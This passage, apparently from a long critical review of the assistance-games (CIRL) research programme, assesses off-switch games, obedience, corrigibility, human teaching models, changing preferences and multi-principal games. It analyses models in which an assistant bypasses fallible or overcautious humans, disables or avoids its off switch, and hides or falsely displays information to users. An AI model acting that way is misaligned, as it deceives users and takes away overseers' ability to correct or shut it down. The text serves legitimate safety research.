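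The argument requires her decision to depend on u. If the robot treats the switch as something that goes off at random, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. But she can follow a fixed rule without adapting to the robot, so the 2014 assistant of Fern and colleagues would defer for the same reason. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that the human is a player, which is the claim that most distinguishes CIRL from the earlier model.

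The mathematics was not new either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their reasoning to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Their contribution was to apply this reasoning to a problem that people outside the programme wanted solved, and to derive deference without rewarding it directly. By Laudan's standard, that deserves some credit, provided the solution still works when the human is imperfect.

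### Humans who make mistakes

The 2016 paper already contained the first difficulty. A robot that is certain of u will wait only for a perfectly rational human, since any other human could only add errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes right, for example when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

For people between these extremes, they assumed that the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

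Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′(u) is how steeply her probability of allowing the action rises with u, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and she is more discerning. The second is what her overrides would cost if they were random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions. They represented a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, which allows for any pattern of mistakes and any belief about u. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the chances that the action is good or bad, G and L the average gain and loss in those cases, and r⁺ and r⁻ the chances that she then decides correctly. Their analysis implies that waiting beats acting when

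p⁻ r⁻ L > p⁺ (1 − r⁺) G.

The left side is the harm that her correct vetoes prevent, and the right side is the benefit that her mistaken vetoes forgo. In the hotel example, suppose Alice errs with probability e whether or not she would like the hotel. The condition becomes 8(1 − e) > 18e, so the assistant asks if she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. If the assistant is more confident, with u uniform from −10 to 90, the condition is 0.5(1 − e) > 40.5e, and it asks only if she is wrong less than 1.2% of the time.

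This is growth by the standard of Lakatos's polyhedra example. The original theorem is the case in which r⁺ and r⁻ are both 1. The new condition covers everyone else and shows which mistakes give the robot a reason to bypass someone. A person who vetoes too many good plans gives it a reason, while one who approves everything does not, even though her oversight is useless. An assistant built this way should therefore bypass overcautious people first. That is a definite prediction about deployed systems, but Wängberg and colleagues did not test it.

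Later work on this point added less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a boundedly rational human, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown in 2016.

### The price of obedience

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is assumed. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot learns from the human's orders. An action's reward is the sum of its features weighted by θ. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what looks best under its current estimate of θ.

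"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. Complete obedience therefore leads to worse results when she is not, and the loss grows as her judgement worsens. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's advantage over an obedient one rose as it learned, while its obedience fell.

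All of this assumes that the robot has the right model. When Milli and colleagues left out features that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still reached the maximum advantage in the end. They concluded that designers should include too many features rather than too few. They also found that a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how noisy the human is, whereas the supposedly optimal robot's actions change.

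They then built a check for missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right model should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The robot therefore obeys ten orders, calculates the share it would have agreed with had each been the first, and keeps obeying indefinitely if that share is too low. In simulation, the check helped when features were missing and did not reduce performance in the long run when none were.

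This response added more than the programme's other early ones because it showed that missing and extra features have opposite effects on obedience, which the off-switch game did not imply. However, the humans were simulated, so the finding is about learning algorithms.

### Programming errors

Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem assumes they haven't. He described a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. In 10% of cases a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot computes +54 instead of −50. The faulty robot prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice.

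The error and the bad value of θ coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she does. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot treats a shutdown order as just more evidence about θ. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can get 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the situations in which the switch works will do so, even for a trivial gain.

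Carey also found a flaw in the ten-order check, which fails when a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Such a robot watches the human choose the good action, records a perfect prediction and then performs the bad one indefinitely. He concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and thought it feasible to describe such systems in the CIRL framework.

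Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed misspecification as future work, and Milli and colleagues dealt with some kinds of it. Carey's sign-error example shows that the theorem holds only for robots whose prior and reward function contain no error that matters. Narrowing the theorem in this way is a retreat, because designers who could guarantee that condition would have much less need for an off switch.

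### When the robot has finished learning

The best-known objection is called "the problem of fully updated deference", the title of a page on the website Arbital. In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to wait for the human to decide only because it may learn something from that decision. Once it has learned everything it can about what the human wants, it no longer has that reason, and a slight disadvantage to waiting or a small chance of human error is enough to make it act alone.

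In the hotel example, the advantage of asking a perfectly reliable Alice fell from 8 to 0.5 when the assistant's estimate of the chance that she wants the hotel rose from 60% to 90%. Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot's estimate converges on the true θ, it eventually obeys only those orders that are optimal anyway.

Whether resistance to correction is a problem depends on what the robot has converged on. If it has converged on the right answer, it disobeys the person only when she is mistaken, which she would presumably want. If it never considered the right answer as a possibility, it can become confident in a false one and stop deferring exactly when she needs to correct it. An observer might not be able to tell the two cases apart, because in both a confident robot overrules a person for what it takes to be her own good. The objection is therefore most serious when combined with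 Carey's.

Researchers in the programme anticipated part of this objection in 2016. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They pointed out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. They planned to study longer games, but eight years later researchers in the programme still listed these as future work. More recently, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has argued that assistants that read people's actions as deliberate hints are corrigible.

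### Does a rational agent always want to know?

In a philosophical critique, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questioned the decision theory behind the theorem. One of his arguments is that signals can mislead, because the assistant may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. He calculated that an assistant with u uniform from −10 to 90 will book without asking if the chance of a misleading signal exceeds about 1.2%. The condition of Wängberg and colleagues gives the same figure, so the mathematics was not new.

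More importantly, Neth inferred from it that if the robot's deference depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right. That is presumably just as hard as writing down the right reward function, which designers can't do and which was the reason for making the robot uncertain. He also distinguished deferring from learning. A robot that may listen to Alice and then choose for itself would never refuse to listen, but with a 2% chance of a misleading signal, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

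His other argument is that some reasonable agents don't value free information. The theorem about information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that sees even a small chance of updating wrongly will sometimes do best by refusing to learn.

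The point about signals is the more damaging of the two, because people misreport their preferences more than 1% of the time in many settings, whereas nobody knows whether future systems will avoid information. A defender could reply that assistants might almost always defer even if deference can't be guaranteed. Neth answered that a single failure could be irreversible and that there is no good reason to expect failures to be rare. This answer works against Russell's hope for provably beneficial machines, but is weaker against someone who only wants a useful assistant.

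### A rational human who knows less than the machine

In the games described so far, the human knows the value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Russell is a co-author, so this is the programme's own work. Each player sees only part of the situation, and the human is perfectly rational given what she sees.

In their main example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

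| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. But when the code is legacy, both users decide wrongly, since the first refuses a gain of 3 and the second accepts a loss of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No pair of policies does better, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

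If the assistant could tell her which type of code it has, she would decide correctly every time, the average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that an assistant that can report everything it sees can always defer. But a little communication may make an assistant defer less. In one of their games, the assistant can be in any of three situations. If it can't send messages, it always waits. If it has two possible messages, it uses them to tell apart two rare situations in which mistakes are serious, and handles the common one without asking. If it has three, it always waits again.

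Giving the human better information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information may also make it ask less often. These effects persist even if the human infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask.

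Garber and colleagues made theoretical progress by Lakatos's definition. They identified the hidden condition in the original theorem, that the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, and proved that deference is optimal whenever this holds, even if the human doesn't know the full state of the world. They also derived consequences that an informed reader of the 2016 paper would have expected to be false. "The Off-Switch Game" concluded that more uncertainty gives an agent a stronger incentive to keep its off switch, so such a reader would expect a less informed assistant to defer more.

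Garber and colleagues argued that even if an assistant avoids shutdown only when this benefits the human, its behaviour matters because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. They left open whether their examples resemble situations that arise in practice. They also assumed that feedback is free, an assumption that Freedman and Gleave had shown in 2022 to be necessary for the original results. Emmons and colleagues found that assistants can also have reasons to tamper with what the human observes.

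### Changing the objective instead

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gave up on deriving deference from the human's payoff. He proved that no single reward function makes an agent corrigible in every environment that contains an off action, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that the reward function scores positively. The last condition holds only if the reward function is badly wrong, so the result is close to a general version of Carey's objection.

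Nayebi's agent has five separate utilities, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never compensate for a failure to defer. In a one-round game, the agent always waits, regardless of what each side knows or how irrational the human is, so it would let the toddler switch off the car. In the file-deletion game, it would run no code without asking, though it could truthfully tell the user which type it had.

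Much of this holds by construction, because the first utility is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off. A less obvious result is that the probability of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to small errors in the agent's learned utilities and planning. A reversed sign in the deference utility would be a large error, so Carey's worry remains, although engineers would have fewer things to verify. Nayebi also proved that a corrigible agent may still do harm on average. His agent is beneficial on average if the human vetoes every action that looks worse to her than shutdown, and if shutdown does no harm on average.

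Nayebi's proposal can't count as a success for assistance games, since it abandons the hard-core claim that the machine's only objective is the human's payoff. It is a rival answer to the same problem, and it makes a different prediction about what an assistant will do when it knows something people don't. Nayebi's assistant will ask them, whereas the kind that Garber and colleagues studied will bypass them.

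### The verdict on this shift

The extension to off switches has been theoretically but not empirically progressive. Wängberg and colleagues and Garber and colleagues turned a theorem about ideal humans into exact conditions for deference, and Milli and colleagues found an asymmetry that nobody had built in. The programme mostly narrowed its claims or postponed work on misspecification beyond missing features and on what happens after learning ends. None of these papers tested its predictions on people or deployed systems.

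This is a more serious problem for Russell's version of the programme than for Hadfield-Menell's. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that theoretical models of this kind can point out what is likely to fail, and by that standard the work has succeeded. Russell wanted a link between uncertainty and deference that would hold however the model was elaborated, but the link now depends on the human's error rate, the robot's prior and perhaps other factors.

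A fairly cheap experiment could improve the verdict. Researchers could recruit people to play the game in which the assistant can be in any of three situations, using assistants trained only on the shared payoff, and vary how many messages the assistants can send. If the assistants deferred less with two messages than with none, but more with three than with two, the programme would have confirmed a prediction that few people would have made without it.

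## What did more realistic assumptions about the human add?

Researchers have since dropped the 2016 game's assumptions that the human plans perfectly, knows what she wants, keeps wanting it and sees everything the robot sees. Teaching is the best place to start because it distinguishes CIRL from the older model of Fern and colleagues, and because researchers have compared this part of the theory with what people do.

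### Teaching on purpose

An optimal pair of policies in the 2016 game requires two rational players who agree on a plan beforehand. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced this requirement with a model from cognitive science. Their human is pedagogic, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and their robot is pragmatic, interpreting her actions as those of someone trying to be understood. People interpret language pragmatically when they take "some of the guests have left" to mean that others are still there.

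The human also makes mistakes. Let Q(a, b; θ) be the reward the pair can expect if she takes action a while the robot's belief is b. She chooses a with probability proportional to

exp(β Q(a, b; θ)),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high β she nearly always chooses the best action. The robot uses the same formula to update its belief. This makes the problem circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret her action, and the right interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solved it by working backwards from the last step and finding, at each step, a choice rule and an interpretation that fit each other.

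In their cooking example, the human wants soup and the robot wrongly expects salad. If she wanted salad, she would add spinach on her second turn, but she waits. The pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, while a robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew her goal does not make that inference. With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. At β = 1, where the human's choices are more erratic, the figures were 29% and 24%, so teaching helps little when the teacher is erratic.

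Fisac and colleagues concluded that value alignment is possible in practice as well as in theory. This overstates what a simulation can show, since their simulated human follows exactly the rule the robot assumes. They acknowledged that the players might settle on a reversed code, as in the paperclip game, but expected people to choose the obvious one. That is plausible if pressing a red button requests a red object, but harder to rely on when the signal is a pause in cooking.

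### Is it safe to assume that people teach?

People do teach when they have a reason to. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used data that Mark Ho and colleagues collected from 60 online participants, who steered around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others heard that a second person would learn from their route, and that they would earn that person's points too. This second group more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles. The experiment doesn't show whether people teach only when the benefit outweighs the loss, which is the risky part of the 2016 prediction.

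Milli and Dragan asked what happens if a robot is wrong about whether someone is teaching. Suppose a robot knows that pavement is fine to walk on but not whether grass is. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching walks on grass or pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Now the robot sees someone on the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, lowers its probability that grass is allowed from ½ to ⅓, whereas a pragmatic robot, which assumes she is, lowers it to 0. If she wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot is now certain of something that may well be false and has no reason to ask her about it.

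They proved that in any game with a shared payoff U,

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, pragmatic).

By definition, a pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher would, and a literal robot is the best response to a non-teacher. Treating a non-teacher as a teacher therefore never turns out better than treating a teacher as a non-teacher.

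This doesn't settle which robot to build. If a share q of users teach, the pragmatic robot is better when

q × (its gain with teachers) > (1 − q) × (its loss with non-teachers),

and the ranking guarantees only that neither the gain nor the loss is negative. It does favour the literal robot for a designer who cares mainly about the worst case.

The human data were less favorable to the pragmatic robot than the theorem was. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the reward function slightly more often. The difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot should have done better, especially since its model of teachers used settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen to match these same demonstrations.

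Part of the explanation is that people vary. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with the same mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

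Giving the robot a more accurate human model may not help either. Milli and Dragan constructed a case in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring goals. A model can score well by predicting actions that make the goal obvious anyway, yet still be wrong about the ambiguous actions, where the robot needs it most. This is awkward for a programme in which researchers plan to keep improving the human model, because they usually check such models by how well they predict behaviour.

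The founding theory predicted that an assistant would do better if it treated people as teachers. The comparison on Ho's data was a fair, if indirect, test of that prediction, and the prediction failed. The participants thought they were teaching a person, and they never saw how the robot responded, so they couldn't adapt to it. One unfavourable result is no reason to abandon a programme, especially when a co-author of the 2016 paper helped to find it, but pragmatic robots are not a confirmed success for the programme.

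### The 2026 reply

In July 2026 Elle Lazarski and Fisac answered this criticism in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, arguing that pragmatic robots are easier to control than literal ones whether or not their model of the human is accurate.

In the example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one more, then the robot does the same. The shape is either wide, which needs both new blocks at the side, or tall, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

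Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. A literal robot reasons that someone who wants the wide shape has to place her block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one might do either. If she places it at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the probability can't go higher however rational the robot takes her to be. If b is below ⅓, the ceiling is below ½, so the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. They end up with the tall shape in both cases, even if she wants the wide one.

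A pragmatic robot works out what she would do with a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes. If she wanted the tall shape, putting her block on top would be slightly better, because a literal robot would then be least likely to spoil the result. A block at the side therefore signals the wide shape. The robot becomes certain after one move, and the pair scores the full 2 points whichever shape she wants.

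Lazarski and Fisac proved that, in the limit of perfectly rational players, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game. The proof assumes that each goal has best actions that no other goal shares, and that using those actions as signals does not reduce the reward. Finding the solution then takes about as much computation as planning for a known goal.

The robot's inference can depend on very small differences in payoff. According to their formulas, if b is 0.2 and the imagined literal robot has a moderate error rate (β = 1), someone who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points by choosing the top over the side. If b is 0.01, she gains only 0.017 points. Yet to overcome its prior, the robot has to assume that she would make the better choice about 99 times in 100. Once people have experience with a pragmatic robot, the difference is much larger, because they lose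 2 points by sending the wrong signal. They may therefore learn the code by using it, even if they would never have derived it.

Whether this answers Milli and Dragan depends on what the robot is wrong about. If b is 0.2 and 20% of people really do want the wide shape, the literal robot succeeds 80% of the time with teachers and non-teachers alike. The pragmatic robot always succeeds with teachers but only 60% of the time with non-teachers, because half of the non-teachers who want the tall shape put their block at the side. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice only if more than half of people teach. If b and the true share of people who want the wide shape are both 0.1, more than 78% have to teach, a higher share than fitted the teaching model in Ho's data.

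But suppose the prior is wrong, so that b is 0.2 although half of people want the wide shape. The literal robot then succeeds half the time, while the pragmatic robot succeeds 75% of the time even if nobody teaches. This advantage matters because Neth objected to the off-switch theorem on the grounds that designers would have to get the prior right. Milli and Dragan's warning still applies when the prior is good and the model of the human is bad.

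By the standard Lakatos set in his discussion of polyhedra, the reply counts as growth, because it states the conditions under which teaching works and derives a new prediction from them. It predicts that people should be able to correct a pragmatic robot's strong but wrong guess with a single move, but should fail to do so with a literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac calculated the robots' beliefs for one example and did not recruit participants, so the prediction is still untested, though a test would be easy to run.

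### People who are still finding out what they want

The human can teach the robot θ only if she knows it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) dropped the assumption that she does. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose the options are restaurants instead. In each round the human suggests a restaurant, the robot books that one or another, and she finds out how much she enjoys it. The robot sees her suggestions but never learns whether she enjoyed the meal.

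If a person knows her own tastes and only makes random slips, the robot can book whichever restaurant she suggests most often. Chan and colleagues proved that this strategy can fail permanently when she is still learning what she likes. For example, she may know that one restaurant is decent and then try a new one that is better on average, but have a bad first meal there. She stops suggesting the new restaurant, so the robot never books it and she never learns that it is better.

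The learner in this proof would have made the same mistake alone, because she always suggests whatever has seemed best so far. The robot doesn't correct the mistake, but Chan and colleagues showed that another robot could. It would book every restaurant occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise follow her most common suggestion. As long as she most often suggests the restaurant with the best average so far, the pair will eventually go to the best one nearly every time.

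Their simulations are better evidence of active harm. They trained robots to help several kinds of simulated learner choose among four options over 50 rounds, and measured the change in total reward compared with no help:

| How the simulated human learns | Robot has the right model of her learning | Robot assumes she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has been best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
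| Repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gives extra credit to options she is unsure of | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that ignored their learning than with no robot. A robot could also do harm by assuming the wrong theory of how the human learns. One that had trained with the learner in the third row left the learner in the first row 2.18 worse off.

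The learner who switches after every bad result does poorly alone, because she keeps leaving good options. But the robot can tell from her suggestions exactly how each round went, so it can do the statistics for her. With the right robot, she came close to the best unaided learner. Chan and colleagues found it surprising that a worse learner can make a better partner, but it is less surprising given how much the robot can learn from her suggestions.

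When the robot had to decide in each round whether to act or let the human choose, it first tried all the options so that she could form an opinion, then watched what she chose, and then took over. Nobody had programmed these phases, and the first one appeared only if the robot's model allowed for her learning.

This relaxation was a small theoretical advance because it identified a failure that the 2016 game can't represent, and a remedy. But the options never affect one another, the situation never changes, and the humans are simulated by scripts, as Chan and colleagues acknowledged. The main lesson from such a simple setting is that it can matter whether an assistant allows for the human's learning. Chan and colleagues didn't show how an assistant would find out the way a real person learns, and the table suggests that a great deal depends on it.

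### Unknown biases

Designers of most early assistants assumed they knew everything about how a person decides except her goal. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant that infers a person's goal and biases together during a single task, and advises her instead of acting.

They tested it on simulated people planning a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. From the 18th interaction on, advice led to better trips than any of the methods that learn the person's goal and then make decisions for them. An assistant that inferred whether someone had the bias also did better than assistants that assumed everybody or nobody had it. In an inventory management task, people with the adviser scored 185.5 on average, compared with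 123.7 alone and 165.6 with the best competing method. A planner that knew the true reward function scored 187.6.

De Peuter and Kaski thought better inference explained only a little of the advantage on the day trips. They attributed more of it to leaving the person in charge, since she can ignore bad advice but not a bad decision the assistant has already made. This is useful support for keeping people in control, but little support for the theory of assistance games in particular. De Peuter and Kaski's model, like that of Fern and colleagues, treats the person's way of responding as fixed.

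By Lakatos's criteria, De Peuter and Kaski's work was a competent repair of a well-known limitation. It also made a new claim, that advice should beat automation when the assistant is unsure of a person's biases. However, the simulated people followed the same decision model that the assistant used, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens if that model is wrong.

### Preferences that change

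Relaxing the assumption that θ stays fixed has caused the programme more trouble. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's preferences change over time and let the assistant influence them. In one example, Bob hates conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, an assistant that scores each step by what Bob wants at that step does best by converting him.

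Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if he started out as a believer, the assistant would work to keep him one, even if he later realized he was mistaken. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found fault with all of them. Some reward influence the person might object to, and others are too cautious to be useful. The strictest allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no assistant, and in Bob's case the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

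This affects the programme's hard core. "The machine's only objective is the human's payoff" has a clear meaning only if there is a single payoff. Russell and Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote this one, and to their credit they reported the difficulty without claiming to have solved it. By Laudan's criteria, it is a conceptual problem that counts against the programme. Lakatos would probably have called it an anomaly that researchers had recorded and set aside. No repair exists yet, so none can be judged progressive or degenerating.

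### An assistant that hides things

Garber and colleagues gave the players different information in the off-switch game. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) did the same for assistance games in general in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They asked whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goal would ever hide information from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and earn the same immediate reward, but give her a strictly more informative view.

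In their simplest example, a user wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Suppose the computer lists three versions and only one is compatible with her other software. The assistant can see which one it is, but it can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list. If it leaves the list alone, she guesses, and is right a third of the time. If it hides the two incompatible versions, she is always right. Every optimal pair of policies therefore involves hiding something. This works without a prearranged code, because she can take the list at face value.

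This is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. A user who knows the assistant's policy of removing incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere. They also proved that if the assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't, or can send her messages freely, it doesn't need to hide anything from her when she plays optimally.

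Their other examples are more troubling. In one, a user picks between two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a machine specialises in graphics processing, and only slightly who made its main processor. Neither machine specialises in graphics, so her choice wouldn't reveal her stronger preference. The assistant's best response is to falsely display one of them as a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use what it learns to make later choices for her. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but a user who doesn't know the policy is deceived. The assistant loses this incentive if the user can tell it what she prefers.

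Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied a more open way to draw out a person's preferences. Their assistant decides which doors to unlock in a maze, and the person sees the layout before choosing her route. The assistant learns where she is heading from how her route changes with the layout.

Human error provides another reason to hide things. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual would tell her which is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. She follows the same noisy choice rule as the human in Fisac's model, with β = 1, so she picks the better of two options that differ by d with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). With the manual, her expected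 score is

½ × 0.731 × 1 + ½ × 0.999 × 7 ≈ 3.86.

With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and she scores 0.982 × 4 ≈ 3.93. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual. The summary helps because it stops her from being careless when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation does not depend on the manual's length.

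The same formula gives the opposite result for a more erratic person. At β = 0.1 she scores about 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, and the manual is better whenever β is below roughly 0.77. At that level of noise she needs to know when the stakes are high. So withholding the size of the stakes should help fairly reliable people and hurt unreliable ones. Few people would guess this without the theory, and an experimenter could check it by measuring each participant's β in one task and using it to predict whether she will do better with the manual or the summary in another. Strictly, the experiment would test the noisy choice rule, which researchers outside the programme also use, so a successful prediction would not support the programme alone.

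The CUDA result is that a helpful assistant removes options that won't work when it can't explain why, which shop assistants do all the time. The theorems about when hiding options becomes unnecessary add more that is new, because they imply that hiding should become more common as the assistant knows more that the user doesn't, and less common as communication gets easier. In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that the best number of products to hide did rise with the assistant's private information. The simulated user was a program they wrote, and they left studies with people to future work.

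Finding that an existing assistant hides things from its users would not confirm the theory, since badly aligned assistants may hide things too. One of their examples comes closer to distinguishing an optimal assistant from a badly aligned one. An assistant tries to install some software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which scores 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which scores 0. If the assistant turns the log on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, and scores ½ on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas Leon Lang and colleagues had shown that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages. Researchers could train one assistant with RLHF and another to solve the assistance game,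 then count how often each leaves the log off in tasks like this.

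## Did adding several principals and conflicting interests predict anything new?

All the assistance games discussed so far have one human. In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that it would be interesting to study a robot that maximises the collective utility of a group of people with competing objectives. They compared this to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people still produce a good collective result.

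The founders therefore had the extension in mind four years before they carried it out, so it isn't an unrelated addition of the kind Lakatos called ad hoc. But the comparison with mechanism design makes novelty harder to achieve, because economists had been proving theorems about conflicts of interest for decades. A result about assistance games is new only if it depends on something particular to assistance.

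The 2016 paper also distinguished CIRL from economists' models of employers and employees. Employees have desires of their own, whereas a robot would do the right thing if its designers could write down the right reward function. Adding several principals brings back conflicting desires, this time among the people the robot serves.

### One robot and several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, 2020) extended the 2016 game to several people. Each of N people has a private reward function and gives the robot one demonstration. The robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, while each person tries to maximise only her own. In the 2016 game, the human had a reason to teach the robot because their payoffs were identical. The new game is general-sum (the players' payoffs may differ without being exactly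 opposed), so a person may do better by misleading the robot.

Suppose three housemates share a robot that cooks whichever dish most of them demonstrate and breaks ties at random. One of them likes curry best, soup nearly as much and salad hardly at all. If one of the others demonstrates soup, the other demonstrates salad and she demonstrates curry, the three dishes tie and she has a one-in-three chance of getting salad. If she demonstrates soup instead, she is sure to get soup.

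The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that almost every rule for collective decisions has this weakness. A rule is straightforward if each person has a choice that is best for her whatever the others do. According to Gibbard's 1978 theorem, every straightforward rule is a lottery over rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person decide. Fickinger and colleagues treated each demonstration as a ballot and the robot's behaviour as the election result. The theorem then applies directly if people care only about what the robot does, not about the demonstration itself.

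Economists usually avoid the theorem by restricting the preferences people may have or by allowing payments. Fickinger and colleagues considered neither suitable, because preferences about real tasks can take almost any form and the robot doesn't pay its users.

### How to fake a demonstration

Voting theorists have also hoped that some voting rules are safe in practice because working out a profitable lie takes too much computation. Fickinger and colleagues showed that this does not protect feature matching, a widely used family of algorithms that includes the one in the 2016 gridworld experiment. A feature-matching robot chooses reward parameters that would make the features of its own behaviour match those of the demonstrations on average.

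For example, let the feature be the number of chillies in a stew, and suppose the housemates want 2, 4 and 6. If all three are honest, the robot uses 4. The third housemate can get the 6 she wants by demonstrating

3 × 6 − (2 + 4) = 12 chillies,

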